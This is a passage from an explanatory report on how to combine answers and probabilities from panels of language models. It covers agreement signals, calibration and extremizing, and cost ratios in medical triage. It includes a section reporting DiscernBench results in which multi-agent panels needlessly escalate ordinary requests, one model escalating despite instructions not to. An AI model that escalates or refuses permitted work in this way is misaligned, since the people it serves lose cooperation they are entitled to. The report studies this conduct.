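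The results come from repeated samples of models with about eight billion parameters, which is a hard case for using agreement to judge whether an answer is right. Agreement was a better guide in a study with much more varied models. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, put 169 radiology questions to 34 models from many developers. A median of 88% of the models chose the most common answer when it was right, compared with 56% when it was wrong. A small majority was thus a useful warning sign in this panel.

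Farajiamiri and colleagues then gave every model the same report of relevant medical evidence. The models' average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, and the median share of models choosing the most common answer rose from 85% to 97%. But the most common answer was right on 149 questions, down from 153, and the number of cases in which at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three. The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the shared report made the models agree much more often without making their most common answer more accurate.

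### Disagreement as a warning about one model

Comparing models may be most useful when a single model seems sure of itself. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a weakness of self-consistency: a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They sample several answers from the model in question and from other models of similar size, then compute two averages. One is the similarity in meaning between the model's own answers, $\bar s_{\text{self}}$, and the other is their similarity to the other models' answers, $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$. These give two kinds of uncertainty:

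$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \bar s_{\text{self}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when a model's answers differ from each other, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when they differ more from the other models' answers than from each other. Suppose a model's answers about the two drugs have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.60 to the other models' answers. AU is then 0.05, which looks reassuring, but EU is 0.35. Their sum, 0.40, measures only how much the model's answers differ from the other models', because the self-similarity cancels out.

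Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks. Wrong answers had a higher EU than right ones mainly when AU was low, and the difference shrank as the model became less consistent. The difference was also clear among the 5% of answers on which the model was most consistent. The sum of EU and AU separated right from wrong answers better than AU alone when each used ten samples in total.

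The method works best on tasks with one right answer, such as factual questions and translation. On open-ended tasks, two good answers can differ in meaning. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that choosing comparison models from different companies worked better than the more complex selection methods the researchers tried.

On AIME 2024, however, Liu found that agreement among samples from one model predicted whether the chosen answer was right better than agreement among different models did, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. The mixed panel still chose the right answer more often. This result covers only 30 problems, so it is weaker evidence than Hamidieh and colleagues' ten tasks, but it suggests that a designer should test both signals.

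### Agreement on easy questions

Models may also agree because a question is easy, in which case their agreement adds little to a simpler measure of difficulty. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of price changes over about three months for 232 assets, mostly shares. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models produced forecasts within seven investment frameworks, which Ramdowar weighted equally.

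The frameworks disagreed more about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to forecast, so larger disagreements came with larger errors. The average forecast missed the actual return by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement and by 21.1 in the quarter with the most. A forecast of no change missed by almost the same amounts, 9.9 and 21.2 points. Choosing the quarter of assets with the least volatile past prices gave an average error of 8.0 points, lower than choosing by agreement.

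For the direction of the price, the value of agreement depended on how the system combined the forecasts:

| | At least six of seven agree on direction | Fewer agree |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the average forecast | 53.2% right | 44.1% right |
| Direction with the most votes | 53.2% right | 54.3% right |

Agreement predicted accuracy under averaging but not under voting. A vote and an average can give opposite answers, as with the panel at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. In this study that happened only when fewer than six frameworks agreed, and in those cases the vote did better. So the lower accuracy on splits came from the averaging. A designer who saw only the first row might have added a fallback when it would have been better to count votes.

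The study is a weak test of agreement in general because the panel had almost no skill. Its average error was 15.15 points, compared with 15.0 for predicting no change. All the frameworks ran on Gemini models, the four forecast periods overlapped, and the results varied considerably between periods. Ramdowar founded the company that runs the forecasting platform, although the findings are hardly favorable to it.

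### Measuring agreement in a particular system

To find out whether agreement shows that a given system's answers are right, the designer should measure its accuracy separately on questions where the models agree and questions where they split. Benchmark figures are a poor substitute, since accuracy on Liu's split answers ranged from 23% to 80%. The test cases should resemble those the system will face and be new enough that the models haven't seen the answers in training. The designer should score the answer the system would return, because an average and a vote can give different results.

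The answer key for the test must come from outside the panel. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, and this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the first because shared errors counted as right. A designer who did this would overestimate the reliability of agreed answers, which is what the test is meant to measure.

Liu suggests that a few hundred labelled questions are enough to use the formula. Measuring accuracy on splits directly may take more. If 15% of questions split the panel, 500 random questions contain about 75 splits, and a measured accuracy of 74% would have a margin of error of about ten points. Reducing that to five points takes about 300 splits, or 2,000 random questions. But a system can detect splits without knowing the right answers, so the designer can collect 300 split questions and 300 agreed ones and have experts label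 only those 600.

Suppose pharmacists check the drug panel in this way and find that it is right on 99% of the questions where its members agree and 60% of those where they split. A split is then a good reason for caution. If the figures are 92% and 88%, a split is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and the designer should look for a different warning sign.

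## What caution does to calibration

A panel that is right 60% of the time when its members disagree still has to state a probability in those cases. Most fallbacks that return a number move it toward 0.5. Defenders argue that this corrects for models that are often overconfident. Critics reply that the models' forecasts are already cautious, and that averaging them produces a number too close to 0.5. Each side can be right about a different panel, because the correct probability depends on how much evidence the members share, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone.

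### Two forecasters and two signals

Suppose two forecasters start from even odds on a yes-or-no question, and each sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. Each then gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated. A signal for "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a signal for "no" divides them by 4. If the signals err independently, two signals for "yes" give odds of 16 to 1.

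| Forecasts | Evidence | Correct probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | Two independent signals | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Two independent signals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | One signal that both saw | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean forecast is underconfident only when the forecasters agree on the basis of separate evidence. A fallback handles only disagreements, where the mean is exactly right if the two signals cancel out.

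They don't cancel in the drug example. If the three members started from even odds and used independent evidence, the combined odds are 9 × 4 × ¼ = 9, so the correct probability is 0.9. If the member at 0.9 already had all the evidence used by the member at 0.8, the 0.8 forecast adds nothing, and the odds are 9 × ¼ = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. The mean of 0.633 is too low by 27 percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second.

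### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove a general version of this result. Any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight. It also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes".

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, explain this by how much forecasts vary across questions. A forecaster with no information specific to each question forecasts the base rate every time, so her forecasts have no variance. The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the further her forecasts spread from the base rate. Pooled forecasts that combined the members' information would therefore vary at least as much as the most variable member's forecasts, but averaged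 forecasts never vary more than that member's.

In the two-signal example, each forecaster's predictions have a variance of 0.09. The best possible pool has a variance of 0.132, but the mean has a variance of only 0.061, as if it came from a forecaster who knew less than either of the two. The mean's Brier score of 0.131 is still better than a single forecaster's 0.160, but worse than the best pool's 0.118. Satopää and Ungar note that the median has the same defect.

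The theorem assumes that the members are calibrated, which language models often aren't. Suppose two independent members always output 0.9 or 0.1 but are right only 70% of the time. When both output 0.9, the correct probability is 0.84, so their mean is overconfident. When they disagree, averaging corrects their individual overconfidence, because the mean is 0.5, which is the correct probability.

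### Extremizing

The usual remedy for a timid pool is to extremize it, or move it away from 0.5. A common formula multiplies the log odds of the mean $\bar p$ by a factor $d$:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = d\,\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a larger factor makes it bolder, and a factor between 0 and 1 pulls it back toward 0.5. In the two-signal example, the correct factor is 2 if the signals are independent and 1 if both forecasters saw the same signal. A popular choice is √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. That would be correct if the two forecasters shared a signal on about one question in eight.

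For the drug panel, the mean of 0.633 corresponds to odds of 1.73. Raising these odds to the power √3 gives 2.58, or a forecast of 0.720. This improves the Brier score by 0.056 if the drugs are safe and worsens it by 0.118 if they are not. The change improves the average score only if the answer to such questions is "yes" more than 67.7% of the time, the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. Extremizing a pool that was already calibrated always worsens its expected score.

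Ranjan and Gneiting use a different curve, the cumulative beta distribution, with two settings fitted to past forecasts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that setting both to 1 gives the plain average, and that the curve can also recalibrate a single forecaster. With both settings at 2, the curve raises 0.633 to 0.695. Unequal settings make the curve asymmetric.

Asymmetry matters because 0.5 is often the wrong point to move away from. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. An average forecast of 0.30 is closer to 0 than to 1, so the formula above lowers it, to 0.19. But the forecasters have raised their estimates above the base rate, so a bolder pool should be higher than 0.30. For independent evidence, the correct pool adds up how far each member has moved from the base rate $p_0$:

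$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_i \left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 0.30, this gives 0.42.

The base rate can reverse the answer to the drug question. Suppose 90% of the drug pairs that people ask about are safe, and every member's forecast already includes this base rate. The forecast of 0.9 then reflects no evidence about this particular pair, the forecast of 0.8 reflects slight evidence of danger, and the forecast of 0.2 reflects strong evidence of danger. If their evidence is independent, the correct pool is 0.1, lower than any member's forecast. A factor of √3 would move the mean in the wrong direction, from 0.633 to 0.720.

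### When to make the pool less extreme

Shared evidence can require the opposite correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) describes two experts who estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Every default rate is equally likely at the start, so the base rate is 0.5. Each expert sees the outcomes of two earlier loans and gives a probability of (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2). An expert who saw two defaults says 0.75, and one who saw one default says 0.5.

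If all four loans are different, a decision-maker can reconstruct the full record from the two forecasts. If one of the loans is the same for both experts, there are only three loans to learn from:

| Forecasts | Mean | Correct pool, four loans | Correct pool, three loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The mean in the last case needs a correction toward 0.5 because it counts one default twice. The first expert saw two defaults, so the loan both experts saw must have defaulted. Together the experts saw two defaults and one repayment.

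Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when forecasters share more of their evidence, the best pool extremizes less and more often does the reverse. They connect this to Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters, who are good at sharing information. Members of a panel that has just finished a discussion have also shared information, by reading one another's reasoning, so an extremizing factor that suited their first forecasts is probably too large for their last ones.

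Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested pools of three statistical models that predicted which of about 1.06 million home loans would default and which of about 73,000 used cars would prove defective. The table gives each forecast's log score, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Method | Loans | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
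| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta curve applied to a weighted average | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Their own pool | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their pool was further from the base rate than the plain average was in about 80% of cases, and closer to it in the rest. Fitted weights alone give most of the pool's gain over the plain average, and the beta curve, which was designed to fix underconfidence, made the weighted average worse on both datasets. Knowing that an average is underconfident in theory therefore helps little in choosing how far to move it.

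### Two tests on language models

Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster, report that language models hedge toward 0.5. They suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. In one of their examples, a model forecast whether a swimming world record would survive another month. It estimated that the chance of survival in any given week was above 99%, then lowered its forecast from 0.98 to 0.97 to allow for unknowns. Their other example is weaker, because the forecast may have been a good one. The model gave a 0.60 probability that a bond index would rise over a month, and the index did rise, but such indices had risen in about 61% of past months.

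Applying the √3 factor to many forecasts gives better evidence. Alur and colleagues report that the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 for the mean of ten runs of OpenAI's o3 on ForecastBench questions from July 2024. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, because the formula barely moves forecasts near 0.5 and those near 0 or 1 have little room to improve. The mean of a split panel often falls in the ranges where the correction matters most.

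The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the full AIA system, with its searching supervisor, also scores 0.1076. Either the supervisor adds nothing once the correction is in place, or the 0.1076 already includes its contribution, in which case the correction improves the score by about 0.005 instead of 0.0064.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, later tried the same factor on forecasts from GPT-5.1, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Neither result comes with a significance test. They also don't test quite the same thing:

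| | One run | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| o3, uncorrected | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| o3, corrected | Not reported | 0.1076 |
| GPT-5.1, uncorrected | 0.1517 | 0.1417 |
| GPT-5.1, corrected | 0.1542 | Not reported |

The improvement is in an averaged forecast, while the deterioration is in forecasts from single runs. Yuan and colleagues at one point call the forecasts they corrected an "ensemble mean", but their score of 0.1517 is for one run per question.

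That difference could explain much of the conflict. Suppose a model's average forecast on a group of questions is 0.6, the answer to 60% of them is "yes", and individual runs give 0.5 or 0.7 by chance. The forecasts of 0.7 are overconfident, because only 60% of those questions come out "yes", and the correction raises them to 0.81. Averaging the runs before applying the correction removes most of this random variation. GPT-5.1's runs seem to have varied more than o3's, since averaging ten of them improved the score by 0.0100, compared with 0.0042 for o3. By the variance identity, these gains imply a typical spread between runs of about ten percentage points for GPT-5.1 and about seven for o3.

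Yuan and colleagues also tried to make forecasts less extreme. Pulling each one toward the mean of a group of logically related questions improved the score to between 0.149 and 0.150, and pulling every forecast toward zero had a similar effect. These gains are small, and a version that worked on log odds worsened the score to 0.155. None of these methods pulls forecasts specifically toward 0.5, so the results are only indirect evidence that forecasts from single runs were too extreme.

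The model and the questions differed too. Yuan and colleagues used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, and gave the 243 from prediction markets as much weight as the 1,344 from datasets. The higher scores suggest that these questions were harder or that the forecasts were worse. Either would make extremizing less useful, because it moves a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 further from the truth.

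Their prompt also told GPT-5.1 to be well calibrated and warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. These instructions are unlikely to explain the failure, because if the warning had any effect, it should have made the model less confident and the correction more useful.

The two results are compatible if the factor suits averages but not single runs, but nobody can tell until someone tests the missing combinations. Yuan and colleagues already have ten GPT-5.1 runs for each question, so correcting their mean would take almost no extra work. If the corrected mean scored better than 0.1417, the earlier failure probably came from noise in single runs. If it scored worse, the likely cause would be the model or the questions.

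Even if the factor suits averages, the best value may differ between tasks. When Alur and colleagues fitted it to a different forecasting benchmark, the score was 0.1104, which loses nearly half of the gain from using √3. With hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median, so people's combined forecasts were also too close to 50% on these questions. Some of this caution may therefore come from pooling or from the benchmark rather than from language models.

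### The price of stating 0.5

A simpler fallback is to forecast 0.5 whenever the panel splits. This gives the best worst-case Brier score if the true probability could lie anywhere in a range that includes 0.5, but another forecast does better when the split questions lean one way. If 70% of them come out "yes", a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on each, while a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, which is better by 0.04 per split question.

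In general, the Brier penalty for answering 0.5 is the square of the distance between 0.5 and the true frequency. It is 0.01 if 60% of the questions come out "yes" and 0.09 if 80% do. For a panel that splits on 15% of questions, a penalty of 0.04 on each split adds 0.006 to its overall Brier score, about the size of the improvement the AIA Forecaster got from the √3 factor.

A calibration check can miss the accuracy lost by answering 0.5 when the models split, because 0.5 is perfectly calibrated whenever half of the split questions come out "yes". If the majority is right on 80% of those questions, answering 0.5 makes the average Brier score 0.09 worse than giving the majority's answer a probability of 0.8, because 0.5 ignores which side had two votes.

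Even a confidence of 0.5 can be far too high when models disagree. On the MMLU-Pro questions that split Liu's panel, the most common answer was right only 23% of the time.

### Calibration on answered questions only

A system that abstains can improve its measured calibration by choosing which questions to skip. Suppose a panel of models agrees on 60 questions out of 100 and forecasts 0.9 for each, and 54 (90%) come out "yes". It splits on the other 40 and forecasts 0.8 for each, but only 28 (70%) come out "yes". The designer could leave the forecasts alone, abstain on splits, or lower the split forecasts to 0.7. The last column below assumes that a user who gets no answer assigns a probability of 0.5.

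| Policy on splits | Average calibration gap on answered questions | Brier score on answered questions | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say 0.8 | 4 points | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0.090 | 0.154 |
| Say 0.7 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

Abstaining looks best if the designer measures only the answered questions, but it leaves users with the worst forecasts overall. The original forecasts of 0.8 were overconfident but still more useful than no answer. The comparison would change if users who got no answer could get a better forecast than 0.5 elsewhere, such as from a pharmacist.

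In the two-signal example, the mean of the two forecasts is perfectly calibrated when the forecasters disagree and too close to 0.5 when they agree. In the extreme case, a system that answered only the questions they disagree on would be perfectly calibrated, but it would answer 0.5 every time.

### Measuring splits and agreements separately

To find out whether caution helps a particular panel, its designer should measure calibration separately on split and agreed questions, because an overall check can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of a panel's forecasts near 63% come from splits like the one over the two drugs, and half from questions on which every member says about 63%. If 73% of the split questions and 53% of the agreed ones come out "yes", the total is 63% and the panel looks calibrated. But it is too cautious on the split questions, where its forecasts should be nearer 73%,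 and overconfident on the agreed ones, where they should be nearer 53%.

For each group, a designer can fit a line that predicts the log odds of "yes" from the log odds of the panel's mean. The slope serves as the factor $d$, and the intercept allows for a base rate other than 0.5. A slope above 1 on splits means that averaging has pulled the forecasts too close to 0.5, and a slope below 1 means that they are still too extreme. The designer should check the fitted correction on new questions, since a factor chosen on one set can do poorly on another.

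In theory, an ensemble of calibrated members with separate evidence should be underconfident when they agree, and a panel of three can also be underconfident when it splits. If the members rely on the same sources, the ensemble's confidence should need little correction when they agree, or a reduction if those sources are often wrong. When they split, its probability may need to move back toward the base rate.

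If the drug panel had 300 splits with means near 0.633, the frequency of "yes" would have a margin of error of about five points. If that frequency were 72%, the √3 factor would be about right for these splits. If it were 63%, the designer should keep the mean, and if it were 55%, even the mean would be too high.

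## When a cautious answer costs more than it saves

Suppose the designer has corrected the drug panel's forecasts, so that combinations given a 63% chance of being safe are safe 63% of the time. Whether the patient should take both drugs still depends on how bad it would be to take a dangerous combination (a miss), to go without a safe one (a false alarm), or to get no answer at all. "Unsafe" isn't always the cautious answer, because if the second drug is her only treatment for a dangerous infection, a false alarm could kill her too, and so could waiting for a referral.

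### Pricing a lone flag

Take the three independent detectors from the discussion of veto rules, each of which misses 5% of dangerous drug pairs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 10% of pairs are dangerous, 10,000 pairs give these results:

| Flags needed to block | Dangerous pairs missed | Safe pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,284 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 65 |
| 3 | 143 | 1 |

Requiring one flag instead of two prevents about 7 misses and adds about 1,218 false alarms, or about 171 for each miss prevented. The two-flag rule is the best of the three unless a miss is more than about 171 times as bad as a false alarm, in which case one flag is better, or less than about half as bad, in which case three flags are better.

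The one-flag and two-flag rules differ only on pairs that get exactly one flag. If $\pi$ is the share of pairs that are dangerous, the break-even cost ratio is

$$R^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{P(\text{exactly one flag} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{exactly one flag} \mid \text{dangerous})}.$$

The break-even ratio here is 9 × 19 = 171, so a pair with a lone flag has a 1 in 172 chance of being dangerous. The ratio would be 19 if half of all pairs were dangerous and 1,881 if 1% were.

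Many people would accept a ratio of 171 if it meant skipping 171 painkillers to prevent one death. But if a miss usually means a day of nausea, and a false alarm means going without an antibiotic, the one-flag rule does more harm than good.

The system could also refer lone-flag pairs to a pharmacist. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, approving such a pair has an expected loss of 100/172, or 0.58 false alarms, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.99. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a referral is best if its own loss is below 0.58 false alarms and the pharmacist gets the answer right.

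### Correlated errors and lenient members

Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, and the effect on the break-even ratio depends on why. The table compares the one-flag rule with the two-flag rule on 10,000 pairs, again with 10% of them dangerous:

| Detectors | Misses prevented | Extra false alarms | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.1 | 1,218 | 171 |
| Errors cluster on hard pairs | 25.7 | 666 | 26 |
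| Shared blind spot | 0.3 | 1,218 | about 3,900 |
| Lenient | 422 | 995 | 2.4 |

In the second row, some pairs are harder than others, as in Liu's model of shared errors, and the correlation between errors is 0.3. Two detectors now miss the same danger more often, so a lone flag is more likely to be right. This makes the one-flag rule a better trade-off than the two-flag rule, although it now misses 8 dangerous pairs, up from 0.1 before.

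The third row has the opposite result. Each detector still misses 5% of dangerous pairs, but this includes 4% that none of the detectors can recognize, perhaps because the interactions are too new. Requiring fewer flags can't catch those, so it adds false alarms while catching almost no additional dangerous pairs.

The last row uses the lenient detectors from the discussion of veto rules, which flag only 25% of dangerous pairs and 4% of safe ones. For these detectors, the one-flag rule does less harm overall once a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who wrongly assumes that detectors are independent and unbiased can therefore overestimate or underestimate the break-even ratio by a factor of more than 20.

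### The cost ratio inside a model's decisions

A language model that tells people whether to go to hospital makes the same trade-off, usually without stating it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, developed a way to recover it. If a missed emergency costs $R$ times as much as an unnecessary visit, the cheapest policy is to send in every patient whose probability of an emergency is above

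$$t = \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a patient should go to emergency care when the probability of needing it is above 0.09. If it is a tenth as bad, the threshold is 0.91. Yamin and colleagues infer this ratio from a model's decisions. They ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, without mentioning how bad either error would be. In a separate query, they ask whether the patient should go now. They then fit a logistic curve to the decisions to find the probability at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". A model that switches at 0.2 acts as though missing an emergency is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

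Six models were each tested at three reasoning settings on 1,248 versions of case descriptions written by doctors. A single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. When the prompt gave no costs, the models leaned toward avoiding missed emergencies, but the strength of this preference differed greatly between models and also changed with the reasoning setting. When the prompt stated a cost ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved with their reasoning switched off.

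Yamin and colleagues use this method to reinterpret a poor result for ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the service recognized only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the problem was an implicit bias against referring patients rather than poor diagnosis.

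This is only partly convincing. A lower threshold normally prevents misses but causes more false alarms, and here there was apparently no such trade-off. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, so a cost ratio can't explain the whole gap. They also couldn't rerun the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, and the comparison includes only 64 emergencies, made up of 16 versions each of four case descriptions.

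A recovered ratio also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, and most of these models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model switches at a stated probability of 0.3, but only 10% of patients given that probability have an emergency. Its recovered ratio is 2.3, while its actual behaviour fits a ratio of 9. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead choose the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on a sample of its own reviewed cases. This works if the model ranks patients well, even if its probabilities are wrong.

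### Excess urgency against missed urgency

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, compared the two kinds of error in 12 models. Each model had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. These are the results for four of the models on 527 cases with a clear correct level:

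| Model | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini are almost equally accurate, but Gemini tends to give answers that are too urgent and GPT-5-mini answers that are not urgent enough. Claude Opus 4.7 is right most often, yet Gemini is the better choice if an answer that is not urgent enough is more than 2.3 times as bad as one that is too urgent. GPT-5-mini beats Claude only if that ratio is below about 0.23. These figures weight all errors of the same kind equally, although some are worse than others. About half of the cases are emergencies, for which no answer can be too urgent, so in a more ordinary mix of patients Gemini's extra warnings would do more harm and prevent less.

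Overstating urgency in some cases doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Llama 3.3 70B often chose "within 24–48 hours" when the right answer was the most or least urgent option. This seemingly cautious answer is too urgent for a cold and not urgent enough for a heart attack.

The form of the answer also changes the trade-off. When the models replied in ordinary conversation and another model judged how urgent each reply was, all 12 overstated urgency less often and understated it more often. Gemini's rate of overstating urgency fell from 18.2% to 6.8%, while its rate of understating it rose from 2.5% to 16.5%. A common failure was to start with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and mention the emergency department only later.

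Both studies mainly test single models, and Yamin and colleagues don't combine models. Linzmayer and colleagues pool the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 217 cases on which doctors disagreed, but they compare the pool with the doctors' opinions and don't test a fallback. In 91% of these cases, more than half of the pooled answers gave the same urgency level, and in 66% the pooled answers were more urgent than the doctors'. A panel of these models would therefore often fail to show that a case was debatable.

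The single-model results still matter for the design of a panel, because different cost ratios alone can split its members. Suppose three models all put the chance of an emergency at 0.15. Two use a cost ratio of 3, which gives a threshold of 0.25, and the third uses a ratio of 10, which gives a threshold of 0.09. The panel splits two to one even though all three estimate the same risk. If the system then follows the most cautious member, it adopts the highest ratio without anyone having chosen it.

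A safer design is to ask each model for a probability without mentioning how harmful each kind of error is, combine the probabilities, and then apply one stated ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. The drug panel's mean probability of danger is 0.367, so the output would be "unsafe" if a miss were more than 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Needless escalation

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests panels directly. Its 600 scenarios come from public records such as aviation accident reports. In each one, someone makes a request at work, and the system must cooperate, refuse or escalate the decision to a higher authority. Each answer is correct in about a third of the scenarios. Every request appears in four wordings, one neutral and three that add pressure, making 2,400 cases.

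Eight models each handled the cases in three set-ups. In the first, the model answered alone. In the second, one specialist examined policy violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and a final responder decided. In the third, three specialists each examined one of these concerns. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and answered again before the final responder decided. The over-escalation rate is the share of cases escalated, out of those where the correct response was to cooperate or refuse.

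| Set-up | Accuracy | Over-escalation |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist and a final responder | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists and a final responder | 55.5% | 28.3% |

In one case, a homeland security analyst asks a librarian for published reports on transport security, through a service for such requests. The policy and hidden-harm specialists recommend cooperating, and still do after the second round. The oversight specialist recommends higher-level review because the subject is security. The final responder, Qwen-2.5-32B, escalates, although it was instructed not to do so merely because the specialists disagree.

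Models differed widely in how often they followed a lone recommendation to escalate. Mistral-Small-24B did so 69.8% of the time, Qwen-2.5-32B 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.7%. Llama-3.2-3B never did, but it followed a lone recommendation to cooperate 80.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Mistral-Small-24B. A final responder can thus apply a veto rule that its designer never wrote, and the veto may not favour the cautious side.

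A concern raised by only one specialist may be right, so following it isn't always a mistake. Mistral-Small-24B made about 2.6 needless escalations of this kind for each correct one. Assuming the other two specialists would have given the right answer in the needless cases, following the lone concern is worthwhile only if a missed escalation does more harm than 2.6 needless ones. Many institutions might accept that tradeoff, but they would need to know the ratio to decide.

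Sheshanarayana and Magar also replaced the final responder with a majority vote over the specialists' first recommendations. Over-escalation fell for seven of the eight models and stayed at zero for the other, lowering the average from 28.3% to 14.7%. For Mistral-Small-24B, it fell from 45.7% to 15.3%. But the vote left between 2 and 491 of the 2,400 cases unresolved, depending on the model, because the specialists split three ways or an answer was unreadable. The vote's averages exclude those cases, and a real system would need another fallback for them.

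The evidence that voting reduces needless escalation is stronger than the evidence that it gives more correct answers. On the cases the vote resolved, it was more accurate than the final responder for six models. In a separate comparison limited to conflicts, with a fixed rule for ties, the final responder was more accurate for every model, by between 1 and 42 percentage points.

The three specialists all look for reasons not to cooperate, so the high escalation rate may come partly from their roles. Removing the oversight specialist reduced over-escalation from 41.9% to 22.7% for Phi-4, but only from 23.7% to 20.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sheshanarayana and Magar say their results describe this design, not discussion between models in general. They ran each set-up once and used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may weigh the specialists' views differently.

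### When stopping is dangerous

An unneeded escalation usually wastes time, but in a self-driving car, the answer that looks cautious can cause an accident. If the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, another vehicle may hit it from behind, though if it misses a real pedestrian, it may hit her. The car can't abstain either, because doing nothing means continuing at the same speed.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In one example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar monitor the road for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. This way, one faulty sensor can't prevent a necessary stop or cause a needless one.

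In the example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues allow for the small sample by estimating miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Braking whenever any sensor detects a pedestrian would reduce that to about once in 168 million, but any false detection by a single sensor would then stop the car.

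This result depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If fog also blinded all three in one encounter out of 10,000, the two-detection rule would miss about one pedestrian in 9,000, ten times as many as the calculation predicts. Braking on any single detection would hardly help, since the car would still miss about one in 10,000. Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors work in different ways, but only for a first analysis, and they warn that their example numbers are not realistic.

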